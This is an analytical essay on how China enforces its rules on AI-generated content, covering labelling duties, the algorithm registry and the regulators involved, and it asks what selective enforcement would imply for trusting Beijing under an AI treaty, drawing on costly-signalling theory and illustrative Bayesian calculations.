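# Selective Enforcement of AI Content Rules in Authoritarian States and What It Means for Treaties

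## The rules, the regulators and the question

China has some of the world's most detailed rules on AI-generated content. Companies that offer AI tools to the Chinese public must screen what those tools produce and label it as artificial, and people who post AI-made material must declare it. Governments have begun to discuss international agreements on AI, and few such agreements would achieve much without China. Foreign officials therefore have a reason to study how Beijing applies its existing rules. Critics say that it enforces them strictly against dissenters and fraudsters but leniently against regime-serving content, meaning content that praises, defends or advances the aims of the ruling party or government, whoever made it. Some conclude from this that a Chinese promise about AI would be worth little. The critics' claim needs evidence that enforcement is slanted, and the conclusion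 needs further evidence that slanted enforcement of content rules at home is a good guide to conduct under a treaty.

The complaint usually rests on contrasts like this one. On 9 June 2026, Chinese authorities announced penalties for accounts that had posted AI-made clips of soldiers. One clip showed an invented Chinese war correspondent at the front, and others spoofed military figures, including the defence ministry's spokesperson, according to Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026). In August 2025, state-controlled outlets had reposted and promoted AI clips in which a Chinese soldier from the Second World War meets a present-day serviceman and learns that his country has become a superpower. Semafor's *Nationalist AI videos inundate Chinese social media* (2025) described the genre, as did Koetse (2025) in *China Trend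 Watch*, a newsletter on Chinese social media.

This contrast alone does not prove selective enforcement. The authorities punished the June accounts for falsehood and for harming the military's image, and did not cite missing labels. The promoted clips appeared about a week before China's general labelling duty began, and Semafor does not say whether they were labelled. A viewer might mistake a false front-line report for news, but would be unlikely to make that mistake with a conversation between soldiers eighty years apart. Not all the punished accounts were critics, either. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) lists one that sought traffic with a sentimental story about a pregnant woman mourning a husband lost on a military mission, which it had invented and urged users to like and share.

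In March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV released an AI video about the Iran war that drew nearly a million likes within hours, according to DW. This video is a somewhat better test of selective enforcement because the labelling duty was in force by then. But it would be evidence only if it lacked a label and a private account had been penalised for the same omission.

### The rules in outline

Four sets of rules matter most.

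- The audio-video rules of 2019, in force since 1 January 2020, were the first. Anyone who uses deep learning or virtual reality to make unreal audio or video must mark it conspicuously and must not use it to spread false news, as China Justice Observer's *Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2019) summarises them.
- The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), or Deep Synthesis Provisions, took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, deepfakes included.
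- The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), or Interim Measures, have applied since 15 August 2023 to generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots. They make providers answerable for the content that their services generate.
- The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), or Labelling Measures, have been in force since 1 September 2025. They distinguish an explicit label, which a viewer, reader or listener can perceive, from an implicit label, which is data embedded in the file that records its AI origin and that the user cannot see. AI companies, app stores, platforms and users each have duties under them.

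The later rules did not repeal the earlier ones, and regulators keep adding more. In May 2026 the regulator ordered platforms to make uploaders choose a content label before posting a short video, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). Rules on AI services that imitate human companions followed in July, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. Anyone who alleges uneven enforcement therefore has to say which rule the unpunished party broke.

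### Who enforces them

The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a state agency that is also the executive office of a Communist Party commission. Its director is also a deputy head of the party's Publicity Department, so the official who oversees the policing of AI content also helps run propaganda. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how the work is divided in practice. The CAC concentrates on AI providers and platforms, checking whether they have registered their services, passed security assessments and labelled their output. It works largely through campaign-style enforcement, which means short periods of intensive policing on a chosen theme.

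The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, targets individuals who use AI to spread falsehoods. One case in Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) concerned a man from Guangxi who used AI to impersonate police officers in promotional videos. The National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, has acted against AI alterations of classic films and programmes. It also hosts an annual competition for AI-made content, and OCPL considers its regulatory role limited compared with those of the other two agencies.

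How the CAC and the police pass cases to each other remains unclear. Local offices also differ. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that during the 2026 campaign, Beijing's regulators told platforms to upgrade their review systems, while Shanghai's pressed them to audit themselves. Most of the daily checking falls to the platforms, which are private companies with commercial reasons to be strict or lax. Enforcement can therefore be uneven without anyone in the central government having decided that it should be.

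### Four causes of uneven enforcement

Selective enforcement means applying a rule unevenly to similar cases, depending on who broke it or whom the breach serves. It can be hard to decide which cases are similar. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, for instance, forbid using the technology to harm the nation's image but not using it to flatter the nation. An official who applied that clause consistently would punish mockery and allow praise, so enforcement would be even although the rule is one-sided. The labelling duty is a fairer test of selective enforcement because it applies to a clip whatever its politics.

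If an unlabelled clip stays online and nobody is penalised, there are at least four possible reasons. Only two of them, political favour and leniency towards firms, amount to selective enforcement.

The Interim Measures defer to the state's separate provisions on news, film or art where these exist, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A broadcaster that makes clips with an in-house model therefore seems to be exempt, although it would still have to declare the clips as AI-generated when posting them on a platform. State media also have internal rules. China Media Project (2025) notes that China Media Group, the conglomerate under the party's Central Propaganda Department, wrote political guidelines into its own.

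The Labelling Measures also let an AI company provide output without an explicit label if a user asks for it, as long as the company spells out the user's duties and keeps a log for at least six months. OCPL found that Dreamina, an image and video generator from the technology company ByteDance, sells watermark-free output to paying subscribers. When an unmarked clip appears on a platform, the company that generated it may have done nothing wrong, and whoever posted it may be at fault.

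Critics usually blame selective enforcement on political favour. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, a newsletter article from February 2026, reports that AI clips mocking foreign rivals tend to circulate undisturbed, including fake live footage of American soldiers arresting the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The writer noticed this while scrolling and did not count clips, and also found plenty of unlabelled clips of ancient towns and landscapes, which have little to do with foreign policy.

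Two cases point the other way, though neither involves AI. ORCA's *The Propaganda Trap of China's Viral Patriotism* recounts that in July 2025 the broadcasting regulator demanded stricter oversight of very short war dramas, a patriotic genre whose absurdities had become an embarrassment. A year later, according to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), a platform owned by the internet company Tencent apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the party's 105th anniversary, on suspicion of violating national policy. Patriotic content is therefore not always exempt from official scrutiny or platform filters, but anecdotes in either direction cannot show whether it is treated more leniently on average.

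**Leniency towards firms for economic reasons.** In April 2026 the CAC found that the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina had broken the labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The penalties included regulatory inquiries, correction orders and warnings, as well as unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible (China Daily, 2026). These penalties look mild, and Beijing has an economic motive for leniency. ChinaTalk argues that it is counting on AI video to help online shopping and short-form entertainment grow, and the CAC says it also aims to foster AI applications. But where no other law specifies a penalty, the Interim Measures provide for warnings and correction orders as the normal first step, and for suspension of a service if the firm refuses to comply or the case is serious. The warnings may therefore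 reflect either favouritism or normal procedure.

**Lack of capacity.** Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day, by OCPL's figures, while one two-month CAC campaign removed 960,000 items of all kinds. Platforms are supposed to recognise AI content by its implicit label, but taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove the label. Detection software is a weak substitute. Commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. Clips made with foreign tools are also harder to identify, because the makers of those tools have no duty to embed the data that Chinese platforms look for.

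Capacity also depends on where a government chooses to direct it. ChinaTalk notes that political dissent rarely appears among the AI clips, and that irreverent videos of Mao Zedong are absent. But many Chinese AI models avoid producing subversive material in the first place, and matching a famous face against a database is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar hillside is real. The scarcity of such clips therefore does not prove that censors can find whatever they want to find.

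These causes can operate together, and it is seldom possible to tell from a single clip which was at work, but comparing many clips could help distinguish them. If limited capacity were the only cause, regulators would miss unlabelled clips at about the same rate whatever the clips' politics, after adjusting for how hard each is to detect. Political favour would lead regulators to act against unflattering clips more often than flattering ones of the same kind, on the same platform, with similar audiences.

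### Why the cause matters to a negotiator

A treaty is a written agreement that states accept as binding. No world police force enforces treaties, so each government has to judge beforehand whether the others intend to comply, and find out afterwards whether they have. Beforehand, it looks for signals, which are acts from which outsiders infer something they cannot observe, such as another government's intentions. A signal is informative only if a government without those intentions would have been less likely to act that way. Afterwards, it relies on verification, which is any means of checking whether another party is complying, such as inspections.

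A negotiator who wants Beijing to accept a limit on some class of AI system could draw different lessons from unlabelled clips that nobody punished, depending on why they went unpunished. If the clips were exempt from the rules, the treaty text should cover state bodies and systems that the public never uses. If regulators lacked the capacity to enforce the rules, Beijing might sign in good faith and still fail to comply. Even that inference is shaky, because supervising a few large AI developers is very different from checking millions of uploads.

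Leniency towards firms is more worrying, because the content rules cover companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba that also build advanced models. A government that overlooks a labelling breach to help these companies grow could be tempted to overlook a treaty breach for the same reason. Political favour would be the worst finding, because it would mean that officials ignore a rule when breaking it serves the state, and a treaty has to hold in exactly those cases.

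When reading this evidence, it therefore helps to split the question "Can China be trusted on AI?" into three narrower ones: whether a domestic rule shows that a government can control AI developers, that it wants to, and that it would restrain itself.

The question of capacity is whether officials have the powers and skills to find out who is building what and to make companies obey when told to stop. A registration system or a suspended app is relevant to this question even if the motive was censorship.

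Political will is harder to infer from a rule, partly because it is not obvious whose will the rule reflects. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, disputes the common belief that party leaders dictate China's AI rules. If it is right, a regulation may reflect the views of the agencies that drafted it more than those of the leaders who would sign a treaty. A government may also sincerely want to control the public output of AI systems but care little about the dangers a treaty is meant to reduce.

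China's AI content rules fall mainly on companies and their users, so enforcing them shows little about whether the state would restrain itself. An AI treaty could require such restraint from its ministries, laboratories and army. The state is also a keen producer of AI content, and Associated Press' *China state media turns to AI to tell its story* (2026) describes how it often uses this content to mock the United States. If the CAC penalised a state broadcaster for breaking the labelling rules, foreign governments would have better evidence of self-restraint than tough treatment of a video app provides.

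## What signalling theory says about domestic rules

A government can say it will keep an AI treaty even if it plans to cheat, because it loses nothing by saying so. Scholars of international relations therefore discount such statements as cheap talk and look for a costly signal, one that a sender without the claimed intention would be unwilling to send because of what it would lose. They also look for a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest later. A domestic AI rule could in principle be either, depending largely on who bears its costs.

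### Four kinds of cost

Most later work starts from two mechanisms set out in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997). A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops. The money is gone whatever happens next, but spending it sends a signal because a leader who cared little about the dispute would have kept it. A leader can instead tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks a promise or abandons a threat. A public pledge does this if people at home would punish the leader for going back on it, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating two ideas that scholars had often confused, since tying hands creates a commitment and sinking costs sends a signal.

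In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Real actions usually combine the two methods. Mobilising an army, for example, sinks costs because it is expensive and ties hands because it improves the odds of winning. Slantchev (2005) showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that leaders can bluff when an action does both.

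In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observes that Fearon's two signals, sunk costs and tied hands, differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. A sunk cost is immediate and unconditional, while tied hands impose a cost later and only if the sender reneges. Quek adds the two remaining combinations. Installment costs fall later but unconditionally, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Reducible costs are immediate, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends the money up front, but the shelters reduce its losses if it goes to war as it threatened.

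Quek then tested all four on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. In the sunk-cost version, X had already incurred the cost and could not recover it. In the tied-hands version, X would incur the cost only if it failed to act on its threat, and in the installment version, X would incur it over time whatever it did. In the reducible version, X had already incurred the cost but would recover all of it by carrying out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

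| Type of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four signalling mechanisms, a low-cost signal was no more believable than a free one. Of these three, sunk costs and tied hands raised credibility when the cost was high, but the difference between no installment costs and high ones was small enough to be chance. Reducible costs, the fourth mechanism, raised credibility at both low and high levels. Quek guesses that this is because people readily believe a sender will act to get its money back.

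The rows are hard to compare because the wording evidently affected the ratings. A costless threat should be the same in every version, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Participants were also judging threats of war between unnamed countries, and a promise of restraint from a government with a known record may work differently. If the pattern does carry over, a government may get no credit abroad for an AI rule that visibly costs it little.

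### Is an algorithm registry a sacrifice?

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted AI measures into the four types of costly signal. They count public pledges to test AI models as tying hands, long-running verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost. They classify licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as sunk costs.

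China requires AI services that could influence public opinion to register their algorithms with the CAC and pass a security assessment before launch. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the registry as one of the earliest experiments in building tools to regulate AI. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had registered, according to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026). An application includes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages, which covers the sources of the training data, the model's performance against 31 listed risks and the company's emergency plans.

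The registry is expensive, but the companies pay most of the cost. The government gets detailed information about the country's AI services and the power to keep out any it dislikes. A sunk cost separates sincere governments from insincere ones only if the insincere ones would refuse to pay it, and a government that wants to police online speech would build this registry whether or not it meant to honour an AI treaty.

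CSET's classification better fits a different sort of government, one that gives something up by regulating. If a party wins office on a promise to leave technology companies alone and then imposes licensing over their objections, foreigners can reasonably infer that it takes the risks seriously. The same legal requirement can be convenient for a government in another country.

Even in China, the registry imposes an economic cost on the state if it holds back an industry that Beijing wants to grow. Scholars disagree about how much it does. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed on such services. But ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes her as reporting that many firms now merely register their assessments with the CAC's local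 offices, and contrasts this with Matt Sheehan's view that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. If Sheehan is right, Beijing accepts a real economic cost in order to control information, but a government planning to cheat on a treaty would want that control too.

Running the registry falls under another heading, installment costs, because officials have to read new filings every year. A government that had passed the rule for show would probably let this work lapse, so years of steady effort are better evidence than the original announcement, though mainly of a lasting wish to control content.

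The best case for the registry as a signal is that it is a reducible cost. An agency that already knows who offers AI models, and already reviews their safety tests, has covered part of the cost of any treaty that requires a register or testing. Complying with such a treaty would therefore cost Beijing less than it would cost a government starting from nothing. But in Quek's mechanism the sender loses what it spent if it breaks its word, and Beijing would lose very little, because its censors would still use the registry.

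### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to put rough sizes on these effects. Suppose a foreign official starts with a 0.4 probability that a government is sincere, meaning that it would keep an AI treaty even when breaking it would pay. The government then passes a detailed rule on AI-generated content. The official reckons that a sincere government would pass such a rule with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, since both want to control what circulates online. The revised belief is:

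(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.43

So the rule has barely changed the official's opinion. Now suppose the official watches for something rarer, a penalty against the government's own state media for breaking the rule. Sincere governments impose one with probability 0.5 and insincere ones with probability 0.05. If the official starts again from 0.4, seeing a penalty raises the belief that the government is sincere to 0.20 ÷ 0.23, or 0.87. Not seeing one lowers it to 0.20 ÷ 0.77, or 0.26. An official who had already reached 0.43 because of the rule would end up at 0.88 or 0.28.

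These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A sincere government is only 1.125 times as likely as an insincere one to pass the rule, but ten times as likely to punish its own broadcasters. Someone who thought an insincere government would pass the rule with probability 0.3, rather than 0.8, would raise their estimate that the government is sincere from 0.4 to 0.67 on seeing the rule passed. People who disagree about whether China's AI rules should count as a signal may therefore be disagreeing about how readily a government that planned to cheat would have passed them.

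A lack of reported penalties may be weak evidence, because a party-state may discipline its broadcasters in private. If outsiders would learn of only one such penalty in five, hearing of none lowers the belief only from 0.4 to 0.38. And if state media never broke the rule, the absence of penalties is not evidence either way, because there was nothing to punish.

A government could also penalise state media just for show. Once it knows that foreigners are watching for such penalties, it can fine a minor outlet with little harm to its own interests. If insincere governments did this with probability 0.3, seeing a penalty would raise the belief that a government is sincere to 0.53, far short of 0.87. Penalties that harm the government's own interests, such as one against a major broadcaster over a popular video that served the government's aims, would be harder to fake.

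### Rules that enforce themselves

A serious objection to looking for sacrifice is that a treaty partner needs Beijing to comply but doesn't particularly need it to suffer. A rule that serves the regime is a poor signal of sacrifice, but it may be an excellent predictor of behaviour, because the government will enforce it without anyone's encouragement. Similarly, airlines and their governments follow agreed air-traffic procedures because a country that ignored them would endanger its own planes.

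The arithmetic supports the objection. If a treaty clause suits the regime, a sincere government might keep it with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.9. An official who puts the chance of sincerity at 0.4 should then expect compliance with probability 0.92. Certainty that the government was sincere would raise this only to 0.95, so looking for signals would achieve little. If the clause hurts the regime, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2, and the same official should expect compliance with probability 0.48. These numbers are also invented, but they show that sincerity matters a great deal for some clauses and hardly at all for others.

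China's conduct gives the objection some support. Chinese AI companies follow the registration rules because an unregistered service cannot legally operate, and Sun argues that subsidies and government contracts lead them to anticipate what the state wants. The state has also acted forcefully when it saw its interests at stake. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, for $2 billion. Chinese authorities barred the co-founders from leaving the country and in April 2026 ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. No treaty obliged Beijing to intervene, and the order cost the company's owners a great deal of money.

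The objection also helps address the fact that Beijing did not write its content rules for foreign negotiators. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional. An unintentional signal can be more useful in this respect, since a government has less reason to stage what it does not expect foreigners to study.

How much this helps a negotiator depends on which AI dangers the regime fears for itself. Zhang expects Beijing to respond decisively when a risk becomes clear and present, because failing to would damage the party's legitimacy. She worries that many AI risks will stay uncertain until it is too late to reverse them. A clause against AI systems that help criminals attack Chinese infrastructure might therefore be self-enforcing, while a clause against a speculative danger might not, even if that danger threatened China as much as anyone.

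A regime also enforces a self-enforcing rule only as far as the rule serves its interests. If critics are right that officials police hostile AI content strictly and flattering content loosely, that is what this argument implies. The same pattern would be a reason to expect Beijing to comply with treaty clauses it likes, but to worry about its compliance with clauses that require it to give something up. Interests also change, and a government that favours a limit on AI while it is behind may come to resent the limit once it is ahead.

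### Would anyone at home punish a broken promise?

A government might still bind itself to clauses that do harm its interests, but only if somebody can punish it for breaking them. The usual view is that democracies are better able to do this, because voters can remove a leader who goes back on a public commitment.

Autocrats can lose office too, usually at the hands of other members of the ruling elite. Soviet party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after securing the secret police's support. Elites can serve as an audience in this sense only if they can organise against the leader without being discovered and stopped, and if they regard the broken commitment as a failure. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. These conditions are hardest to meet under personalist rule, where one person controls the security services and decides who gets high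 office.

The record of military disputes between 1946 and 1999 fits this account. When a democracy threatened or used force, the target had an estimated 27% chance of responding with military action. The figure was about the same for single-party regimes but 48% for personalist regimes, which suggests that targets took personalist regimes' threats less seriously. This is an indirect measure of credibility, because a target may resist or give way for many reasons. It is also unclear which type of regime China now is. The Communist Party still has the collective bodies of a single-party state, but the legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term. His colleagues become less able to punish him as his personal power grows.

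Ordinary citizens are sometimes an audience too. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that an authoritarian government sends an informative signal when it lets nationalist crowds protest, because protests are risky and damaging to repress. Once people are in the streets, conceding to the foreign country becomes dangerous, which makes a tough stance more believable. In the two crises between China and the United States that Weiss studied, Beijing's handling of anti-American protests affected what American officials believed about Chinese resolve.

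Both bodies of evidence concern threats, but an AI treaty is a promise of restraint. Nationalists who would be furious with a leader for backing down before Washington might well applaud one who secretly overtook it in AI. Weiss's mechanism could even make a treaty harder to reach, because it makes concessions more politically damaging. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) similarly finds it unclear whether US voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain. But it also cites a survey experiment by Takei in which audience costs helped make assurances credible, so they might still help with a treaty.

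People also cannot punish a breach they never hear about. A free press can expose a government that hides a forbidden AI project, but the Chinese press would have great difficulty doing so. Party insiders might know, but they would probably have approved the project. A domestic rule on AI-generated content does little to change this and gives Chinese citizens no obvious way to hold the leadership to an agreement with foreigners.

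### What Chinese companies hear

Zhang thinks Beijing wrote its AI rules mainly for a domestic audience rather than to impress other governments. Chinese agencies often disagree and issue conflicting policy statements, which makes it hard for investors to tell where the government is heading. The agencies must settle their differences to pass a formal rule, so the finished text shows which side won and is a more credible guide to policy than a speech.

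On this account, the Interim Measures of 2023 were a favourable signal to the industry. Between 2020 and 2022, a regulatory crackdown had cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. The CAC's first draft of the new rules, in April 2023, appeared to continue that crackdown. It required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, and it gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal material. The final version called for appropriate measures and due diligence, dropped the deadline, and added the exemption for services that are not open to the public. Zhang concludes that officials who wanted to develop AI had prevailed over those who wanted tight control, while strict controls on information stayed in place.

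Zhang doubts that Beijing is strongly committed to strict regulation, because the government also invests in AI, supplies data for it and is a major customer, though a foreign reader could easily take the same document as proof that Beijing is prepared to restrain its AI companies. Her account is based on the wording of the rules and the circumstances in which they appeared, and it would be weaker if the CAC had gone on to apply the softer text harshly.

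Her work also offers a way to rank Chinese legal promises. During the trade war of 2018 to 2020, American negotiators pressed China to write its concessions on technology transfer and intellectual property into national law. They believed this would make the concessions harder for Beijing to break, because many agencies and courts apply a national law. By that standard the Interim Measures are a weak commitment, since they are provisional rules and not a national law. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which has included provisions on AI since 1 January 2026, should be a stronger one.

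But even a national law binds the Chinese leadership only loosely. Zhang quotes a saying among Chinese lawyers that law settles small cases and politics settles major ones. A dispute over whether to comply with an international AI agreement would be a very major case, so by this saying politics would settle it.

### When power and intentions change

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the government sending the signal will be much the same, and in much the same position, when it has to keep its promise. AI puts this in doubt. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two difficulties they describe apply to any state that might gain a large lead in AI.

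Signals can fail because of what has been called the power-shift problem. A signal reflects today's costs and incentives, but the promise has to hold in a future where the state may be far stronger. A fine that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer, and other governments might no longer be able to impose it. Even painful sunk costs fail as signals, because an aggressive state that expects to dominate its rivals gains more from keeping them calm in the meantime than a peaceful one does, so it will accept any cost the peaceful one accepts. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tied hands would work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the gains from domination.

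Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. A state could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. However, the assets would have to be worth more than the advantage the state was giving up, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Signalling models give each state a fixed "type", a set of hidden characteristics such as how aggressive it is. But real governments change their leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when overwhelming power comes within reach. The official who saw a government punish its own state media now puts the chance of sincerity at 0.87. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that, before the treaty is tested, new leaders or new ambitions will make that evidence worthless and return the official to the original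 0.4. The chance that the government will be sincere at that point is then (0.7 × 0.87) + (0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.73. For the official who saw only the rule and reached 0.43, the same discount lowers the figure to 0.42.

Both problems are worst for an agreement that limits the most powerful AI systems, where a government that cheated successfully might gain a lasting advantage. They matter much less for an agreement to label AI-generated content or report accidents, since breaking it would bring little power. Patell and Guest point out that even when an agreement covers the most powerful systems, rivals may doubt that AI can deliver such dominance, or expect any lead to be temporary. A government that holds either view might settle for moderate reassurance that lasts a few years.

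They also suggest that regular diplomacy can help when intentions change, because each round gives new evidence of what a government wants. A record of domestic enforcement can help in a similar way, because foreign officials can follow it from year to year and see whether enforcement changes when the leadership does, or when Chinese AI companies pull ahead.

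## What the legal texts and their history show

None of China's main rules on AI-generated content exempts state media or government bodies by name. But the rules favour content that supports the party, and they leave important terms undefined, which lets officials choose what to punish. So some of the unevenness critics describe comes from the law itself.

### Who has to obey

The main prohibitions in the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply to "any organization or individual", and the Chinese central government defined the users of deep synthesis services just as broadly. Read literally, this wording covers ministries and state broadcasters as well as private companies.

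The Provisions apply only to services provided within Chinese territory, according to another translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). This limit matters for propaganda aimed at foreigners. *China's Deep Fake Law Is Fake*, published by AFCEA, an American association of defence communications specialists, calls the law's application "patchy". It gives the example of an AI-generated newsreader that read a story about gun control in the United States as part of a pro-Beijing influence operation.

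The example is weak evidence of selective enforcement. The company Graphika discovered the videos in late 2022, before the Provisions took effect. Even now, the Provisions would not obviously cover a clip made with a foreign tool and posted on a foreign platform. AFCEA also quotes the January 2022 draft as if it were the law, including a fine that the final text dropped. But the case points to a gap in the rules, which do little to restrain AI propaganda outside China.

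The Interim Measures are narrower because they exempt organisations that do not offer AI to the public. The Chinese central government's list of exempt organisations includes industry associations, companies, research institutions and public cultural bodies, and ends with "etc." Government agencies and news outlets are not on the list, although the "etc." could include them. A private company that uses a model in-house is also exempt, so the exemption depends on how an organisation uses AI, not on who owns the organisation. The 2024 draft of the Labelling Measures contained a similar exclusion, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The final version has no such clause and applies to service providers that the earlier rules already cover.

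The clauses that defer to other rules are the closest thing to an exemption for state media. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces an official question-and-answer document in which a CAC official confirms that the Labelling Measures, like the Interim Measures, defer to separate state rules on news, film and art. The official does not name any such rules. In principle they could benefit a private film studio too, and a newsroom would still have to follow the rules for news. But China restricts what non-state outlets may publish about public events and government actions (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*), so special rules for news would mostly apply to outlets that the party or state controls.

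The texts neither exempt state bodies nor expressly include them, but this silence is not a legal defence. If a party newspaper posts an AI clip on a video platform without declaring it, and no special rule applies, it has broken the same duty as any other user. A regulator who ignores the breach is not applying a legal exception.

### Political preferences in the text

Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to "adhere to the correct political direction". Article 6 forbids anyone to use deep synthesis services to harm the nation's image, and Article 15 requires a security assessment of tools that can generate objects or scenes affecting the nation's image.

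The references to the nation's image were added late. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a translation of the January 2022 draft, does not include them in the corresponding articles, which mention national security, social stability and the public interest. It is unclear who asked for the change. The following year, the Interim Measures repeated the ban on harming the nation's image and encouraged companies to generate "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content.

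The older Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, in force since March 2020, go further. They divide online content into material to encourage, discourage or ban. The encouraged category includes publicity for Xi Jinping Thought and the party's policies. Sheehan notes that platforms must use their recommendation algorithms to "actively present" such material. The Interim Measures give AI providers the legal responsibilities of content producers, which seems to bring chatbot output under the same scheme.

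A platform that promotes a patriotic AI clip and demotes a satirical one may therefore be doing what the law requires, so unequal promotion is poor evidence of selective enforcement.

The rules on news are only partly one-sided. Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions forbids providers and users from making or spreading fake news, without defining it. The next sentence, also missing from the draft, requires people who republish news made with deep synthesis to take it from an "internet news information source unit". The Provisions don't define this term either, but it appears to mean an outlet the authorities have approved as a source for others to reprint. Someone who reposts an AI-made report from an unapproved site therefore breaks the rule even if the report is true.

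Approved outlets gain a privileged place in the circulation of news, but the ban on fake news still applies to them. Even so, a local regulator seems very unlikely to rule that the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, has broken it.

### Labels and consent

The duties to label content and obtain consent are much more neutral. Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to attach a technical mark that does not interfere with use. This mark later became the implicit label. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label, now called the explicit label, for services that might confuse or mislead the public, including voice cloning, face swaps, realistic virtual scenes and chatbots that imitate human writing. Article 18 prohibits anyone from removing or hiding either label.

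The Labelling Measures turned these short clauses into linked duties for four groups (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, full translation).

- AI providers must add explicit labels suited to the medium, such as a notice on a video's opening frame or a sound cue in an audio clip. They must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content.
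- App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and check their labelling materials if so.
- Platforms must look for implicit labels in uploaded files and add a visible notice to AI content.
- Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it and use the platform's labelling function.

A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and specifies how to make the labels. It also reserves space in the metadata for information that could show whether someone has tampered with the labels. The regulators did not require digital watermarks, because they considered them technically difficult and potentially expensive for companies.

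The notice a platform must show depends on its evidence that a clip is AI-generated. If the metadata identifies the clip as AI-generated, the notice must say so. If only the uploader has declared it, the notice says that the clip may be AI-generated. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it must mark the clip as suspected AI content.

That last duty leaves a loophole, because the Labelling Measures require a platform to check every file's metadata but do not specify how thoroughly it must look for other traces. A platform that examined satire closely and patriotic clips casually might not break the letter of the rule.

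A platform does not have to take a clip down because it lacks a label. The 2022 draft would have made providers stop transmitting unlabelled content until it was labelled, but the final Provisions dropped this requirement. Under the Labelling Measures, platforms are supposed to add a notice instead. Anyone who finds an AI clip without its maker's label should therefore check whether the platform has added one before concluding that someone ignored a breach.

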